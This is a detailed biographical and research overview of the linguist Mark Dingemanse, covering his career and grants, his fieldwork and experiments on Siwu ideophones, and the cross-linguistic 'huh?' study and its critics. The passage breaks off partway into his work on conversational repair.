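# Mark Dingemanse: career and research in linguistics

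## Training, posts, grants and prizes

Mark Dingemanse (born in Middelburg in 1983) is a Dutch linguist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, where he has held a chair since 1 September 2025. He studies how people use language, mostly in everyday conversation, and how well language technology handles it. He started out in African languages, with a doctorate on the vivid sensory words of Siwu, a language of eastern Ghana. Outside linguistics he is best known for the finding that some version of the word "huh?" seems to exist in every language, which won him and two colleagues an Ig Nobel Prize in 2015.

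Four terms recur in Dingemanse's work. His chapter *‘Ideophone’ as a comparative concept* defines ideophones as marked words that depict sensory imagery. An example is Japanese *kirakira*, for something that glitters. Marked words stand out from the words around them, and in the Max Planck Society's *How to paint with language*, Dingemanse mentions doubling, lengthening and a separate intonation among the signs. Iconicity is a resemblance between a word's form and its meaning, as in "woof" for a dog's bark, an example from Van Hoey (2024), *Borrowing iconic words*. An interjection is a word that can stand alone as an utterance, like the "mhm" a listener uses to let a speaker carry on. In other-initiated repair, a listener signals trouble and the speaker repeats or clarifies. For example, one person mentions a name, the other asks "huh?", and the first says the name again.

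### Studies and posts

Dingemanse went to Leiden University in 2001 to study African Languages and Cultures. He was in the first generation of his family to attend university, and he discussed what that meant in *Summer interview (6): ‘The human imagination knows no boundaries’* (2020) in Vox, Radboud's independent magazine. At 17 he had read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on consciousness and recursion, and he said it was a large part of why he went into science. His role model at Leiden was the linguist Felix Ameka, whose motto, as Dingemanse remembered it, was that one shouldn't follow a single template.

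Dingemanse did not plan an academic career, partly because he did not know how one worked. He did not learn that PhDs existed until his third year. He paid for his studies by running a graphic design business that made corporate identities and websites, and he told Vox that he might still be enjoying that work if his doctoral position had fallen through. He took his master's degree in 2006, according to Radboud University's *Mark Dingemanse appointed Professor of AI*.

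Dingemanse held his doctoral position at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen, and Radboud University conferred the degree. By his own account, he applied without fully realizing that the people there were world leaders in their field. His English was poor at first, which made lunch with international colleagues difficult, and he had to learn to speak up among experts. *Mark Dingemanse, Ph.D*, an entry on the user-edited website Academic Tree, lists two supervisors, Ameka from Leiden and Stephen Levinson of the Max Planck Institute. Dingemanse defended his thesis, *The Meaning and Use of Ideophones in Siwu*, in 2011 and received the doctorate cum laude, the Dutch mark of distinction.

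He then stayed at the institute. Academic Tree lists him in the institute's Language and Cognition department from 2010 to 2018, so the post overlapped with the end of his doctorate. He worked there as research staff, later as senior investigator, and served as PhD dean of the institute's graduate school. During these years he moved from studying one Ghanaian language to large comparisons of conversation across many languages. At some point after the doctorate he spent a year as substitute professor at Ghent University in Belgium, and he collaborated with groups in Aarhus, Birmingham, Hong Kong and Sydney.

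In 2018 he became associate professor in Radboud's Department of Language and Communication, with his own research group and an affiliation at the Donders Institute, the university's centre for brain research. Seven years later Dingemanse, a linguist who trained in African languages, became professor of "AI: Language diversity and communication technologies" in the Faculty of Arts.

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' profile *Mark Dingemanse* still lists him under his old rank of associate professor and as the head of a project that ended in July 2024.

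Dingemanse thought that coming from outside academia was somewhat useful because it left him less attached to traditions and less interested in strategy. Shortly before the Vox interview, someone had asked him whether he tracked which professors were about to retire, and the idea had never occurred to him.

### Grants, and what he thinks of them

Individual grants from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded much of Dingemanse's career. Since 2000, the council has awarded Veni, Vidi and Vici grants, named after Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered", to researchers working on subjects they choose themselves. The Veni is for people who have recently finished a doctorate, the Vidi for those with some years of successful research since then, and the Vici for senior researchers who have already developed their own line of work. University of Groningen's *Veni, Vidi, Vici-laureates* gives current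 ceilings of €320,000 for a Veni and €850,000 for a Vidi. An older scale from Wageningen University & Research, which probably applied when Dingemanse held his, gives €250,000 over three years for a Veni and €800,000 for a Vidi. A Vici is worth up to €1.5 million over five years.

According to Rathenau Instituut's *NWO Talent Programme research grants by university and type of grant*, NWO had awarded over 5,800 of these grants, and 12% of them, about 700, were Vicis, the third step. At most about 700 researchers, including Dingemanse, can therefore have completed the set in a quarter of a century.

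Dingemanse's Veni grant, "Towards a science of linguistic depiction", ran from 2015 to 2018. Depiction means showing what something is like instead of describing it. He wrote on his blog, The Ideophone, that he had put off the final report for a long time and then enjoyed writing it, because it made him see how much the research had owed to serendipity.

Dingemanse won the Vidi in the 2017 round for "Elementary particles of conversation", a study of small words such as "mm", "huh?" and "oh". NWO funded 86 of the 571 admissible proposals in that round (15%), according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Vidi grant for Dingemanse and Martin*. He had moved to Radboud by the time the project began. Radboud University's *Elementary particles of conversation* dates the project from 1 October 2018 to 1 July 2024, nine months longer than the usual five years for a Vidi.

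Smaller grants also supported Dingemanse's work. A Hong Kong research fund gave 700,134 Hong Kong dollars (about €80,000) to a project on how people learn ideophones. The University of Hong Kong's *Exploring the learnability of ideophones through articulatory and manual gestures* lists Youngah Do as leader and Dingemanse and Arthur Lewis Thompson as co-investigators. From April 2023 to December 2024, Dingemanse also worked with the Netherlands eScience Center on software for exploring recorded conversation. This project, described in Radboud University's *Digital tools for analysing conversation*, was an offshoot of the Vidi grant.

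NWO announced his Vici on 29 February 2024, and the University of Amsterdam (2024) reported the same round that day. According to Delta's *Three Vici grants awarded to Delft researchers*, NWO funded 35 of 337 proposals, or just over 10%, a lower success rate than for the Vidi. Dingemanse received €1.5 million for "Futures of language", a project on how language and technology shape each other.

Radboud University has published two different start dates for the five years. Its *Futures of Language* gives 2024–2029, while the appointment notice for his chair and his staff profile, *Prof. M. Dingemanse (Mark)*, give 2025–2030. The later dates are the better guide to when his team has been at work, because he wrote both passages containing them in the first person. The earlier dates may count from the year of the award.

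Dingemanse has benefited from competitive grant funding but is critical of it. He told Vox in 2020 that he knew "what kind of a lottery it is". In the year he got the Vidi, two of his other applications for large grants failed, though he thought they were perhaps better written. He considered researchers who just miss out no worse than those who win, and spoke of a kind of survivor's guilt at holding a place that someone else had lost out on. He would rather see universities get a much larger fixed budget, with fewer grants for which good proposals have to compete.

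His own case gives little support to the comparison with a lottery. If each of his three applications that year had the Vidi's 15% chance, luck alone would have given him at least one grant about two times in five. One success in three is therefore unremarkable for a lottery, but also for a careful jury, and only Dingemanse, who wrote all three proposals, has judged which was best. Low award rates show that money is scarce. To show that the choice among good proposals is arbitrary, we would need to know how often a second panel would pick the same winners. His argument about fixed funding does not really depend on this, because even if juries ranked proposals perfectly, a 10% award rate would still mean that nine in ten applicants had wasted their work on a proposal.

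He was also doubtful about the reform then under way, in which NWO and the universities wanted to judge researchers on more than publications. Dingemanse agreed that relying on impact factors, which measure the standing of a journal, was "idiotic", but he worried that many assessors would go on counting publications anyway. Applicants would then need excellent teaching and public lectures as well as the papers, which he called having to "play chess on even more boards". He also sharply criticised the universities as employers, saying that many scholars carried outlandish workloads on temporary contracts and had to leave after a few years because universities used employment law to avoid offering permanent jobs.

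When asked what he was doing about this, Dingemanse named one concrete measure, which was using his Vidi grant to hire postdocs and no PhD candidates. He said there was "simply a surplus of PhD candidates" and that the hard part of a career was finding the next job after the doctorate. Three of the project's members, Andreas Liesenfeld, Marieke Woensdregt and Natalia Levshina, all had doctorates, which is consistent with this. The measure is modest, since postdocs are also temporary and the people in them face the same difficulty finding a job a few years later.

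Dingemanse's Vici grant pays for postdocs and PhD candidates in linguistics, conversation analysis and human-computer interaction, as well as computing power and software engineers, according to Radboud University's *Vici grant for Mark Dingemanse (CLS)*. Liesenfeld and Alianda Lopez moved from the Vidi project to the Vici project. Marlou Rasenberg, whom Academic Tree lists as a doctoral student of his until 2022, also joined.

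### Prizes and memberships

Dingemanse won his first prizes for his thesis. In 2012 it received the AVT/Anéla Dissertation Prize, given jointly by the Dutch associations for general and applied linguistics, and in 2013 an Otto Hahn Medal, the Max Planck Society's award for young researchers. The Dutch edition of *New Scientist* named him one of its 25 talented young scientists of 2017.

Dingemanse received two more awards within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2020. He and Tessa van Leeuwen of the Donders Institute shared the Radboud Science Award for research on synaesthesia, the mingling of the senses that leads some people to see letters in colour. Their collaboration began by chance, when she gave a talk at the Max Planck Institute and he thought it would be fascinating to combine her subject with his.

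The other was the Heineken Young Scientists Award in the Humanities, which the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences gives to one humanities scholar every two years. It came with €10,000 and a work of art, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Heineken Young Scientists Award 2020 in Humanities awarded to Mark Dingemanse* (2020). In the Heineken Prizes' statement, the jury praised the unconventional questions he asked on the "margins" of linguistics, his habit of making data and methods freely available, and his work for a wider public, which included co-founding Stemmen van Afrika (Voices of Africa), a website on the continent's languages.

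Dingemanse told Vox that individual awards "too often put scholars on a pedestal", and he preferred to see this one as encouragement for people who go against the grain. Colleagues at conferences had given him pitying looks for his own choice to study the structure of everyday conversation, as if to tell him that he would never make a career of it.

In 2025 he and Liesenfeld were candidates for another prize, the Huijbregtsenprijs, with the European Open Source AI Index. They founded the index to survey how open AI models really are.

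Dingemanse later became a member of two learned societies. One is the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities, founded in 1752 and the oldest in the country, whose members nominate new ones. Radboud University's *Karin Roelofs and Mark Dingemanse appointed members of the Royal Holland Society* is undated but gives his title as professor, which places the appointment after September 2025. He may have been admitted in the same round as the five Groningen researchers in the University of Groningen's February 2026 report, *Five UG researchers appointed to the Royal Holland Society*. Dingemanse said he valued the Royal Holland Society as a place where scientists meet people from the rest of society.

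The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, which gives the Heineken award, elected Dingemanse in 2026. It has about 600 lifetime members. Radboud University explained in its announcement that colleagues inside and outside the Academy nominate candidates, and expert juries in each field select the new members. The Academy elected 16 people that year, seven women and nine men (Leiden University, *Internist-infectiologist Meta Roestenberg and Arabist Petra Sijpesteijn elected as members of KNAW*, 2026), and scheduled their installation for 28 September 2026.

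## Fieldwork and experiments on ideophones

Dingemanse did his doctoral fieldwork in Akpafu-Mempeasem, a village of about 1,200 people in the mountains of eastern Ghana, where he spent about a year and a half in all. The villagers are Mawu, a people of about 12,000 who mostly grow rice, cocoa, cassava and yam on small plots, as he wrote in *Ezra Pound among the Mawu*. Their language, Siwu, has hundreds of ideophones, and he wanted to know what these words mean and what people do with them.

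European scholars had been describing ideophones in West African languages since the 1850s, mostly as a curiosity. The philologist Max Müller called such words "playthings, not the tools of language", and in 1910 the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl took them as a sign of primitive thinking. English, French and German have few ideophones, so linguists who started from those languages had no obvious category for them.

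Field linguists often ask speakers to translate words or sentences, but this works badly for ideophones. William Samarin, an earlier specialist, wrote in 1971 that some of the meanings he had isolated rested almost entirely on speakers' gestures, and that he had tried without success to get people to explain the words without gesturing. Another linguist, Lioba Moshi, called ideophones "semantically empty". Dingemanse replied in *Folk definitions in linguistic fieldwork* (2015) that keeping hundreds of meaningless words would be as pointless as having hundreds of versions of "what-d'you-call-it".

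### The methods of the thesis

For his doctoral thesis, *The Meaning and Use of Ideophones in Siwu* (2011), Dingemanse combined several methods, the most basic of which was filming people talking. In *Ideophones in unexpected places* (2009), he reported that he had over ten hours of video and had transcribed 75 minutes of it. Those 75 minutes contained about 3,000 utterances and 240 ideophones, or roughly three ideophones a minute. Workers squeezing palm fruit remarked that the pulp was *pɔtɔpɔtɔ* (mushy). His landlord came home from the farm in heavy rain and announced that he was *kpɛtɛ̀ɛ̀* (soaked to the skin).

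Earlier studies of how people use ideophones had relied mostly on storytelling, where one expects vivid language. Dingemanse concluded from the everyday conversations that speakers use ideophones to share in what somebody saw or felt, and to work out who is in the best position to judge it. For example, a worker handling palm pulp can call it mushy with more authority than someone walking past.

He also found ideophones in speech that is not improvised, which is hard to reconcile with the older view of them as spontaneous outbursts. The Siwu reply to a morning greeting is *a rɛ kpoo?* ("Did you sleep soundly?"), where *kpoo* is an ideophone for the stillness of the night. Of 54 funeral dirges he had collected, 12 prominently featured an ideophone.

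Another part of the thesis used stimuli, materials designed to get people to describe what they perceive, in six sensory domains. Siwu speakers used ideophones so readily that Dingemanse called these words the sensory words par excellence, and they described textures mainly with ideophones. *Ideophones and the aesthetics of everyday language in a West-African society* (2011) describes the same tasks. Other researchers can use the same materials in another language and compare the answers. The tasks show that Siwu speakers describe sensations with ideophones, but not that ideophones are mainly about sensation, because every question was about a sensation.

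For *The semantic structure of sensory vocabulary in an African language* (2012), Dingemanse and Majid gave 14 native speakers 58 cards with an ideophone on each and asked them to put together words that "are akin", in as many groups as they liked. In the combined results, the words fell into groups such as taste, surface appearance, toughness, roughness and silence. Speakers did not sort words by whether they were good or bad, strong or weak, although these distinctions often organise emotional vocabulary. They also did not group words just because they sounded alike, such as *gìlìgìlì* (circular) and *gelegele* (shiny). The texture groups closely matched the dimensions of touch that psychologists had found in the laboratory, such as rough against smooth.

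The choice of words may have favoured this result. Dingemanse and Majid took 38 ideophones that had occurred at least twice in five hours of conversation, and added 20 that speakers had used often in the perception tasks. About a third of the words were therefore chosen because people had used them to describe sensations. The 38 words from conversation are better evidence, and a few of them, like *pɛpɛɛpɛ* (precisely) and *pelee* (completely), are hard to call sensory.

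To learn what each ideophone meant, and not only which ones were similar, Dingemanse used folk definitions, which are speakers' spoken explanations in their own language and in their own way. Between 2007 and 2009 he filmed four speakers separately, explaining the same 60 ideophones. He went on to cover more than 200 with one of them, Ruben Owiafe, whom he called his senior teacher.

Filming helped Dingemanse define *gìlìgìlì* and *minimini*, which both have to do with roundness. On paper, the explanation by a man called Foster amounts to "it's *gìlìgìlì*" and "it's *minimini*", which doesn't explain either word. On film, he traces a circle in the air for the first and moulds a ball with both hands for the second. The other three speakers, at other times, made the same distinction with their hands. These gestures, which Samarin had tried to get rid of, allowed Dingemanse to gloss the words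 as "circular" and "spherical".

Several linguists had claimed that ideophones nearly always come with gestures. Dingemanse checked this against his recordings of everyday talk and found the claim too strong. Gestures accompanied ideophones more often when people were telling stories, which explains why researchers working from stories had overestimated the link. But when a speaker uses both an ideophone and a gesture that depicts something, the two tend to happen at the same moment.

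Several of these methods need little more than a camera or a pack of cards, and other fieldworkers can copy them. In 2025 Dingemanse and Bonnie McLean, a linguist who works on Japanese and related languages, published a toolkit of methods for documenting ideophones.

### Depiction and resemblance

Dingemanse thinks that only some ideophones are vivid because they sound like what they mean. Siwu supports this view, since he estimated that only about 8% of its ideophones imitate a sound.

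The ideophone *mũnyɛ̃mũnyɛ̃* describes twinkling light. Light makes no sound for the word to imitate, but the word's repetition matches the way the light comes and goes, and *mũnyɛ̃* cannot occur on its own. By contrast, *dzâ*, for a sudden appearance, is a single short syllable for a single short event. Dingemanse calls this match between the structure of a word and the structure of an event Gestalt iconicity. He admitted that he had no conclusive proof of the match, but it would be odd if the two words had each other's meanings, and speakers explaining *mũnyɛ̃mũnyɛ̃* make flashing gestures in time with each repetition.

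The Siwu ideophones *pimbilii*, *pumbuluu* and *pɔmbɔlɔɔ* all describe a protruding belly, with *pimbilii* used for the smallest and *pɔmbɔlɔɔ* for the largest. The differences between their vowels follow the differences in size, though none of the words resembles a belly by itself. About a fifth of Siwu ideophones belong to sets like this one, in which the resemblance between sound and meaning appears only when the words are compared.

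The Siwu ideophone *fututu* means "pure white", and it is difficult to find any resemblance between its sound and its meaning. Siwu speakers nevertheless feel that it renders its meaning particularly well, which they do not feel about an ordinary verb like *yuɛ*, "to be green".

Dingemanse argues that speakers present ideophones as depictions. They make the word stand out from the rest of the sentence, for instance by stretching it. In his 2009 count, speakers set off about two thirds of the ideophones in some such way. The listener then takes the word as a picture of the scene and looks for a likeness in it. Dingemanse compares this to the frame of a painting. Paintings differ enormously in how much they resemble anything, but we look at them as pictures because they are framed. *‘Ideophone’ as a comparative concept* gives the example of Duchamp's *Nude Descending a Staircase*, which Theodore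 Roosevelt compared to a rug. Ruben Owiafe explained the idea more simply by pointing to his right and then to his left, and saying, "If you see this here, you see how it is here."

The argument risks explaining too much. If a word resembles its meaning, that supports iconicity, and if it doesn't, the frame can explain why people think it does. The theory needs a prediction that could fail, and Dingemanse gave one at the end of the thesis. He predicted that people would find more resemblance in a word when they heard it as a performance than when they heard it the way experimenters normally present words.

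He had some indirect support from the linguist Kimi Akita, who asked Japanese speakers to judge the size of what an invented word referred to. The speakers were more inclined to associate the sounds with size when the word resembled an ideophone, and most inclined when it also appeared in the kind of sentence where ideophones typically occur. This is encouraging, although the words were invented and the speakers had heard ideophones all their lives.

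### The hierarchy and the revised definition

Dingemanse proposed that languages extend their ideophones from what is easiest to depict in speech to what is hardest. Sound comes first because speech is itself sound. Movement comes next because it often accompanies sound. Visual patterns, textures and other sensations can follow because many of them, like movement, unfold over time and have a degree of intensity. Inner feelings and states of mind come last.

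A language can stop anywhere along this path, but it should not skip a stage. There should be languages whose ideophones cover only sound, or only sound and movement. A language with ideophones for feelings but none for sound would refute the proposal. Dingemanse knew of no counterexample in 2011, but he had not searched systematically, and he asked others to test the idea on more languages.

Anyone looking for a counterexample will have to decide which words count as ideophones. In Siwu, words that imitate sounds behave differently from other ideophones. For instance, they cannot serve as verbs. A linguist who excluded such words from the ideophones of another language could create an apparent counterexample through that choice alone.

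In *Revising an implicational hierarchy for the meanings of ideophones* (2020), McLean tested the ordering with speakers of varieties of Japonic, the family that includes Japanese. The speakers were most likely to use ideophones for stimuli representing sounds, movements, shapes and textures. This fits the idea that speech suits some kinds of experience better than others, and it puts shape and texture close to the front of the order. The study does not settle whether languages can skip a stage, which would require inventories from many languages, including ones with small ideophone systems.

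The need to compare languages also led Dingemanse to change his definition of ideophones. In his thesis he had defined them as marked words that depict sensory imagery. In 2019 he also required them to belong to "an open lexical class", meaning a recognisable group of such words that speakers can add to. He thought linguists had been assuming this all along. Without this requirement, the definition does not clearly separate a language like Siwu from one like English, which has scattered clusters of suggestive words. *Twirl*, *curl* and *whirl* share some sound and meaning, but they behave like other English verbs and speakers do not perform them.

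Dingemanse found in *Making new ideophones in Siwu* (2014) that Siwu speakers coin new ideophones in conversation, which is direct evidence that the class is open. He used native speakers' judgments to tell new words from established ones. Listeners can understand a new ideophone because the speaker performs it in the same way as a familiar one. His published totals for Siwu also grew, from at least 400 in 2012 to more than a thousand in 2019, but most of that increase probably comes from further collecting.

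In an earlier essay for general readers, Dingemanse gave English *kerplop* and *boom* as familiar examples of ideophones. Under the 2019 definition they are marginal, because English has no open class of such words. He accepts this because he treats each part of the definition as a matter of degree. Sign languages have many signs that resemble their meanings, but on present evidence he does not think they have ideophones, because these signs do not form a separate class.

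### Guessing, learning and rating

If ideophones resemble their meanings, people who do not know the language should be able to guess those meanings. In *What sound symbolism can and cannot do* (2016), Dingemanse, Schuerman and colleagues played 203 ideophones from Japanese, Korean, Semai, Siwu and Ewe to 82 Dutch listeners, who chose between two possible meanings for each word. Listeners heard either the original recording or one of three computer-made versions. The first version kept the consonants, vowels and prosody (melody and rhythm), the second only the consonants and vowels, and the third only the prosody.

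The listeners beat chance in all four versions, but not by much. They got a little over 65% right with sounds, compared with 50% for guessing, and were slightly above chance with movement, shape, texture and colour. This agrees with putting sound first in the hierarchy, but does not support a gradual decline from movement to the other senses.

The result did not support strong claims about sound symbolism, the idea that speech sounds carry meaning of their own. Much of the evidence for such claims comes from invented words such as *bouba* and *kiki*, which people consistently match to a rounded and a spiky shape. Experimenters design these words to differ as clearly as possible, and people did worse with real words. Dingemanse and colleagues also found that neither the consonants and vowels nor the prosody could account for the effect alone, so a single vowel or consonant cannot be expected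 to convey a meaning regardless of how someone says the word.

Gwilym Lockwood, then a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute, studied learning instead of guessing, which is an artificial task. In 2016 Lockwood, Dingemanse and the neuroscientist Peter Hagoort taught Dutch speakers a set of Japanese ideophones, half with their real translations and half with the opposite. A word for "fast", for example, might be taught as "slow". Participants later remembered 86.7% of the real pairs and 71.3% of the false ones. After being told about the false translations, they chose the true meanings 73% of the time. In a companion experiment with ordinary Japanese adjectives, it made no difference whether the translation was real or reversed.

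In a later experiment, reported in *Iconicity in Ideophones* (2023), Van Hoey, Dingemanse and colleagues taught native Cantonese speakers ideophones and adjectives from Japanese, Korean and Igbo. The participants guessed the meanings of the ideophones above chance but remembered them only about as well as the adjectives, which is evidence against the idea that ideophones are easier to learn than other words. This result is compatible with Lockwood's if much of the difference in his experiment came from the false translations, which clashed with the sound of the words and made them harder to remember. Recordings of brain activity in his study also supported this explanation, so a misleading form may hinder learning more than a fitting form helps it.

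Work on measuring iconicity provided the most useful test of the depiction argument. In 2023 McLean, Michael Dunn and Dingemanse had English speakers guess the meanings of about 300 Japanese words and rate how much each word resembled its meaning. The two measures generally agreed, but ideophones got higher ratings than ordinary words even when people guessed both equally well. People were also more confident in their guesses for ideophones, including the wrong ones. This is close to what Dingemanse had predicted in the thesis, since people seem to perceive a resemblance in words that look like depictions even when they cannot use it to guess the meaning. Ratings alone therefore exaggerate how much people can tell about an ideophone's meaning from its form.

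In *The Anatomy of Iconicity*, Punselie, McLean and Dingemanse (2024) then tried to identify what people were responding to. They counted the known correspondences between form and meaning, such as repetition for a repeated event, in each of 239 words from five languages. Words with more correspondences were easier to guess and got higher ratings. The framing therefore doesn't fully explain the results, since resemblance also has an effect when a word has enough of it.

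Dingemanse and Tessa van Leeuwen approached the same question through synaesthesia, in research for which they shared a prize. With Christine Cuskley and Simon Kirby, they asked 1,164 Dutch speakers, over 200 of them synaesthetes, to choose colours for vowel sounds. People tended to give lighter colours to vowels like "ee" than to vowels like "oh". A vowel's category in Dutch predicted their choices better than its acoustics did, so even this seemingly direct association is influenced by the language people speak. About 70% of participants gave similar colours to similar vowels, although they did not all choose the same colours. Both synaesthetes and non-synaesthetes did this, but synaesthetes did it more consistently.

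This research is compatible with the old principle that the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary. In a 2015 review, Dingemanse, Damián Blasi, Gary Lupyan, Morten Christiansen and Padraic Monaghan argued that languages benefit from both arbitrariness and iconicity. Iconic words can be easier to connect to their meanings, but if every word resembled its meaning, the names of similar plants or animals would sound alike and people would mix them up. They also distinguished iconicity from systematicity, a statistical pattern such as a slight difference in sound between a language's nouns and its verbs, which can help children sort words into classes even when the words don't resemble their meanings.

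On this view, most ordinary vocabulary is still arbitrary, and so is much of the ideophone vocabulary. In Siwu, *saaa* describes a cool sensation, as from ginger, and *suuu* a burning one, as from pepper. Their similar forms suggest that the words belong together, but Dingemanse found no reason other than convention for *a* to mean cool and *u* to mean burning.

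## Comparing conversations across languages

Unrelated languages usually have different-sounding words for the same thing, as expected if only convention links most words to their meanings. "Dog", for example, is *chien* in French and *inu* in Japanese. Dingemanse's best-known finding, which he came across while working on something else, is that "huh?" is an exception and sounds similar in many unrelated languages.

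Dingemanse belonged to a team at the Max Planck Institute, led by the linguist Nick Enfield, that compared how people deal with misunderstandings in different languages. In *Huh?*, Enfield, Dingemanse and colleagues surveyed 20 spoken languages and one sign language. In most of the spoken ones, a listener who has missed something can use either a question word, like English "what?", or an interjection, like "huh?". The question words were completely different, for example *ti* in Cha'palaa (Ecuador) and *aki* in Duna (Papua New Guinea). But all 20 spoken languages had an interjection for this purpose, and the interjections sounded strikingly alike.

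### The "Huh?" study

Dingemanse, Torreira and Enfield followed this up in *Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* (2013), listing the interjection in 31 languages, 20 from the survey and 11 from other published work. Written sources rarely specify how an interjection sounds or what people do with it, so the researchers relied mainly on ten languages they could study in recordings: Cha'palaa, Dutch, Icelandic, Italian, Lao, Mandarin, Murrinh-Patha (an Aboriginal language of northern Australia), Russian, Siwu and Spanish. Dingemanse supplied the Dutch and Siwu data.

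The team collected 196 tokens (individual occurrences) from video recordings of informal conversation, about 20 per language and never fewer than ten. They counted only tokens that started a repair. People also use such words to show surprise or to press for an answer, but the team excluded those uses so that they were comparing the same function in every language.

Three annotators listened to the tokens in random order, with no information about the language. They scored each one for its vowel, its intonation, how nasal it was, how it began and whether the mouth was closed. As a check, the team measured 13 Cha'palaa and 12 Spanish tokens acoustically.

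In all ten languages the word had one syllable and no final consonant. Its vowel always fell within a small range, roughly that of "bet", "bat" and "hut", and speakers never rounded their lips as they would for "oh". Most instances began with the vowel, and the others began with an *h* or a glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh". The pitch rose in eight of the languages and fell in Icelandic and Cha'palaa, where questions with words like "what" also normally have a falling pitch.

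Dingemanse and colleagues wrote that "huh?" is much more similar across languages than chance would allow. They argued this by comparison. The question words do the same job in the same languages, but vary widely in their sounds and length. Languages also had many other sounds available, since phoneticians recognise at least 64 simple consonants and "huh?" uses two. The team did not run a statistical test, but the contrast is large enough to be convincing without one. They also suggested that "huh?" varies across the world about as much as *dog* does across dialects of English, but they did not measure any dialects.

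Dingemanse and his colleagues called "huh?" universal only in a qualified sense. Every spoken language probably has a short, questioning interjection for starting a repair, but its exact form varies between languages. They thought Spanish speakers would probably be confused if someone spliced the Cha'palaa version into a Spanish conversation.

The second claim, that "huh?" is a word, depends on these local differences. Earlier researchers had classed it as a "non-lexical" sound, closer to a grunt. Unlike a sneeze, however, it has to be learned. In Spanish it is *e*, with a vowel that Spanish already uses and a pitch that rises by about seven semitones. In Cha'palaa it is *a*, and the pitch falls by about two. Dutch and Icelandic have an *h*, and their speakers often start the word with it. Russian and Mandarin have neither an *h* of this kind nor a glottal stop, and none of their tokens began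 with either. Enfield and colleagues recounted that the linguist James Matisoff took a long time to recognise the equivalent of "huh?" in Lahu, a language of Southeast Asia, because its intonation differed from that of the English word.

The evidence for these local forms is uneven. The acoustic measurements covered only two languages, which happen to differ in both vowel and pitch. Lao and Siwu speakers' vowels vary more, so it is less clear that they aim for a particular vowel.

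### Why the words are alike

Dingemanse and colleagues doubted the explanation that "huh?" is an inborn grunt, though they admitted that it is as hard to rule out as to support. Laughter and cries of pain have forerunners in other mammals, but the researchers knew of none for "huh?". People also choose "huh?" from alternatives such as "what?" and "sorry?", which they cannot do with a sneeze. Children seem to learn it like other words. According to earlier research, American children use it erratically at two and a half and perfectly at five.

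The team proposed convergent evolution instead. Sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar bodies because both have to move through water. In conversation, the corresponding pressure comes from timing. The next speaker usually starts within 100 to 300 milliseconds, so listeners often have to plan a reply before the other person has finished. A listener who has missed something can't plan a reply but is under the same pressure to respond. They need a sound that takes almost no preparation and gets the other person to speak again. A single syllable with the tongue and lips nearly at rest is quick to produce, and questioning intonation prompts an answer. Words used for this purpose would therefore drift towards that form and keep it while the rest of the vocabulary changed.

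The explanation doesn't settle whether the words arose separately or go back to one ancient word that these pressures kept from changing. It predicts that newly described and newly emerging languages will have a similar word. A language that used *bi* or *rororo* instead would count against it. Argentine Sign Language offers some support, because its users can start a repair just by raising their eyebrows, the signed counterpart of questioning intonation.

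This improved on an idea in the earlier survey. The team had noted there that people often lean forward when they have missed something, which pushes air out of the lungs and might help produce a sound like *ha*. They conceded that it was hard to imagine how to test this.

### Pereltsvaig's objections

The linguist Asya Pereltsvaig criticised the study in detail that same month in *Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* (2013), published in Languages of the World. A Los Angeles radio programme had invited her to support the study on air, but turned her down when she offered to explain its pitfalls as well. The authors do not seem to have answered her directly, but their paper already addressed some of her points.

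Her objection to the sample is largely right. Its ten languages are about 0.1% of the world's total, half of them are Indo-European, and none is from South Asia, Central Asia, the Middle East or North America. The wider list adds Chintang from Nepal and several languages of Mexico, but nothing from Central Asia or the Middle East. Eleven of its entries also come from published examples of the word, and searching for examples can't identify a language that lacks it. The survey's 20 spoken languages are better evidence, because the researchers checked recordings for the word. But even if those 20 were a random sample, finding the word in all of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with its absence from up to 14% of languages. So "huh?" is certainly widespread, but the claim that every language has it is still a prediction.

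Pereltsvaig's objection was weaker for Russian, her native language. She had found no use of *a?* to start a repair in months of going through recorded conversations for other research. For a week she mumbled at her family and friends, who all answered *čto?* ("what?"). But the study had at least ten Russian tokens from video recordings, contributed by Julija Baranova, who later described the Russian system in *Other-initiated repair in Russian* (2015). A few clear recordings are enough to show that people use a word this way. Pereltsvaig's experiment may show that *čto?* is more common among people she knows, which would not contradict the study.

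The survey transcribed the Russian, Mandarin and Siwu words with an *h* at the start, but the closer study transcribed all three without it. The closer study did not cover the other 21 languages on the list, so their transcriptions may be wrong in the same way.

She also doubted that the word takes minimal effort. The vocal cords are open at rest and have to close for a glottal stop, and English speakers could drop the initial consonant and say "uh?". The paper partly answers this, since most tokens had no initial consonant, but it does not explain why speakers would ever add one. Saying "mm?" with a closed mouth takes even less effort. Speakers of most of the ten languages did use such forms, mainly when sitting close together, but they were not the most common form in any language. Presumably sounds made with an open mouth are easier to hear. If so, the word is a compromise between ease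 and audibility, and the theory would need to specify how the two trade off before it could predict an exact form.

Pereltsvaig asked what evidence there was that children learn "huh?", and thought age five was early to master it, since French children don't master words like *pourtant* ("nevertheless") until they are eight or ten. The paper did cite evidence, but only for American English, and "nevertheless" is surely harder to learn.

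She also suggested that languages had borrowed the word from each other. Borrowing, which the paper does not discuss, may well explain why Spanish and Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, both have *e*. It is a less likely explanation for languages as far apart as Lao, Siwu and Murrinh-Patha. Cha'palaa has also been in contact with Spanish, but its word differs from the Spanish one in both vowel and pitch.

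Finally, Pereltsvaig questioned why the study mattered. The New York Times had presented it as part of a challenge to Noam Chomsky's view that grammatical structure is inborn, and she rightly doubted that the sound of one interjection was relevant to that view. The study's proposed mechanism is more important, because if conversation can shape "huh?", it should also shape other small words such as "mm" and "oh".

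### How people repair misunderstandings

"Huh?" is only one way to start a repair. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues studied the whole repair system in 12 languages from eight families, including English, Argentine Sign Language and Yélî Dnye, spoken on an island off New Guinea. They wanted to know whether the way people use language varies with culture, as many researchers had assumed, or is largely the same everywhere.

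In 48.5 hours of informal conversation between relatives and friends, Dingemanse and his colleagues found 2,053 repairs, or one about every 85 seconds. Press releases rounded this to 90 seconds. About 95% of repairs started within just over four minutes of the previous one.

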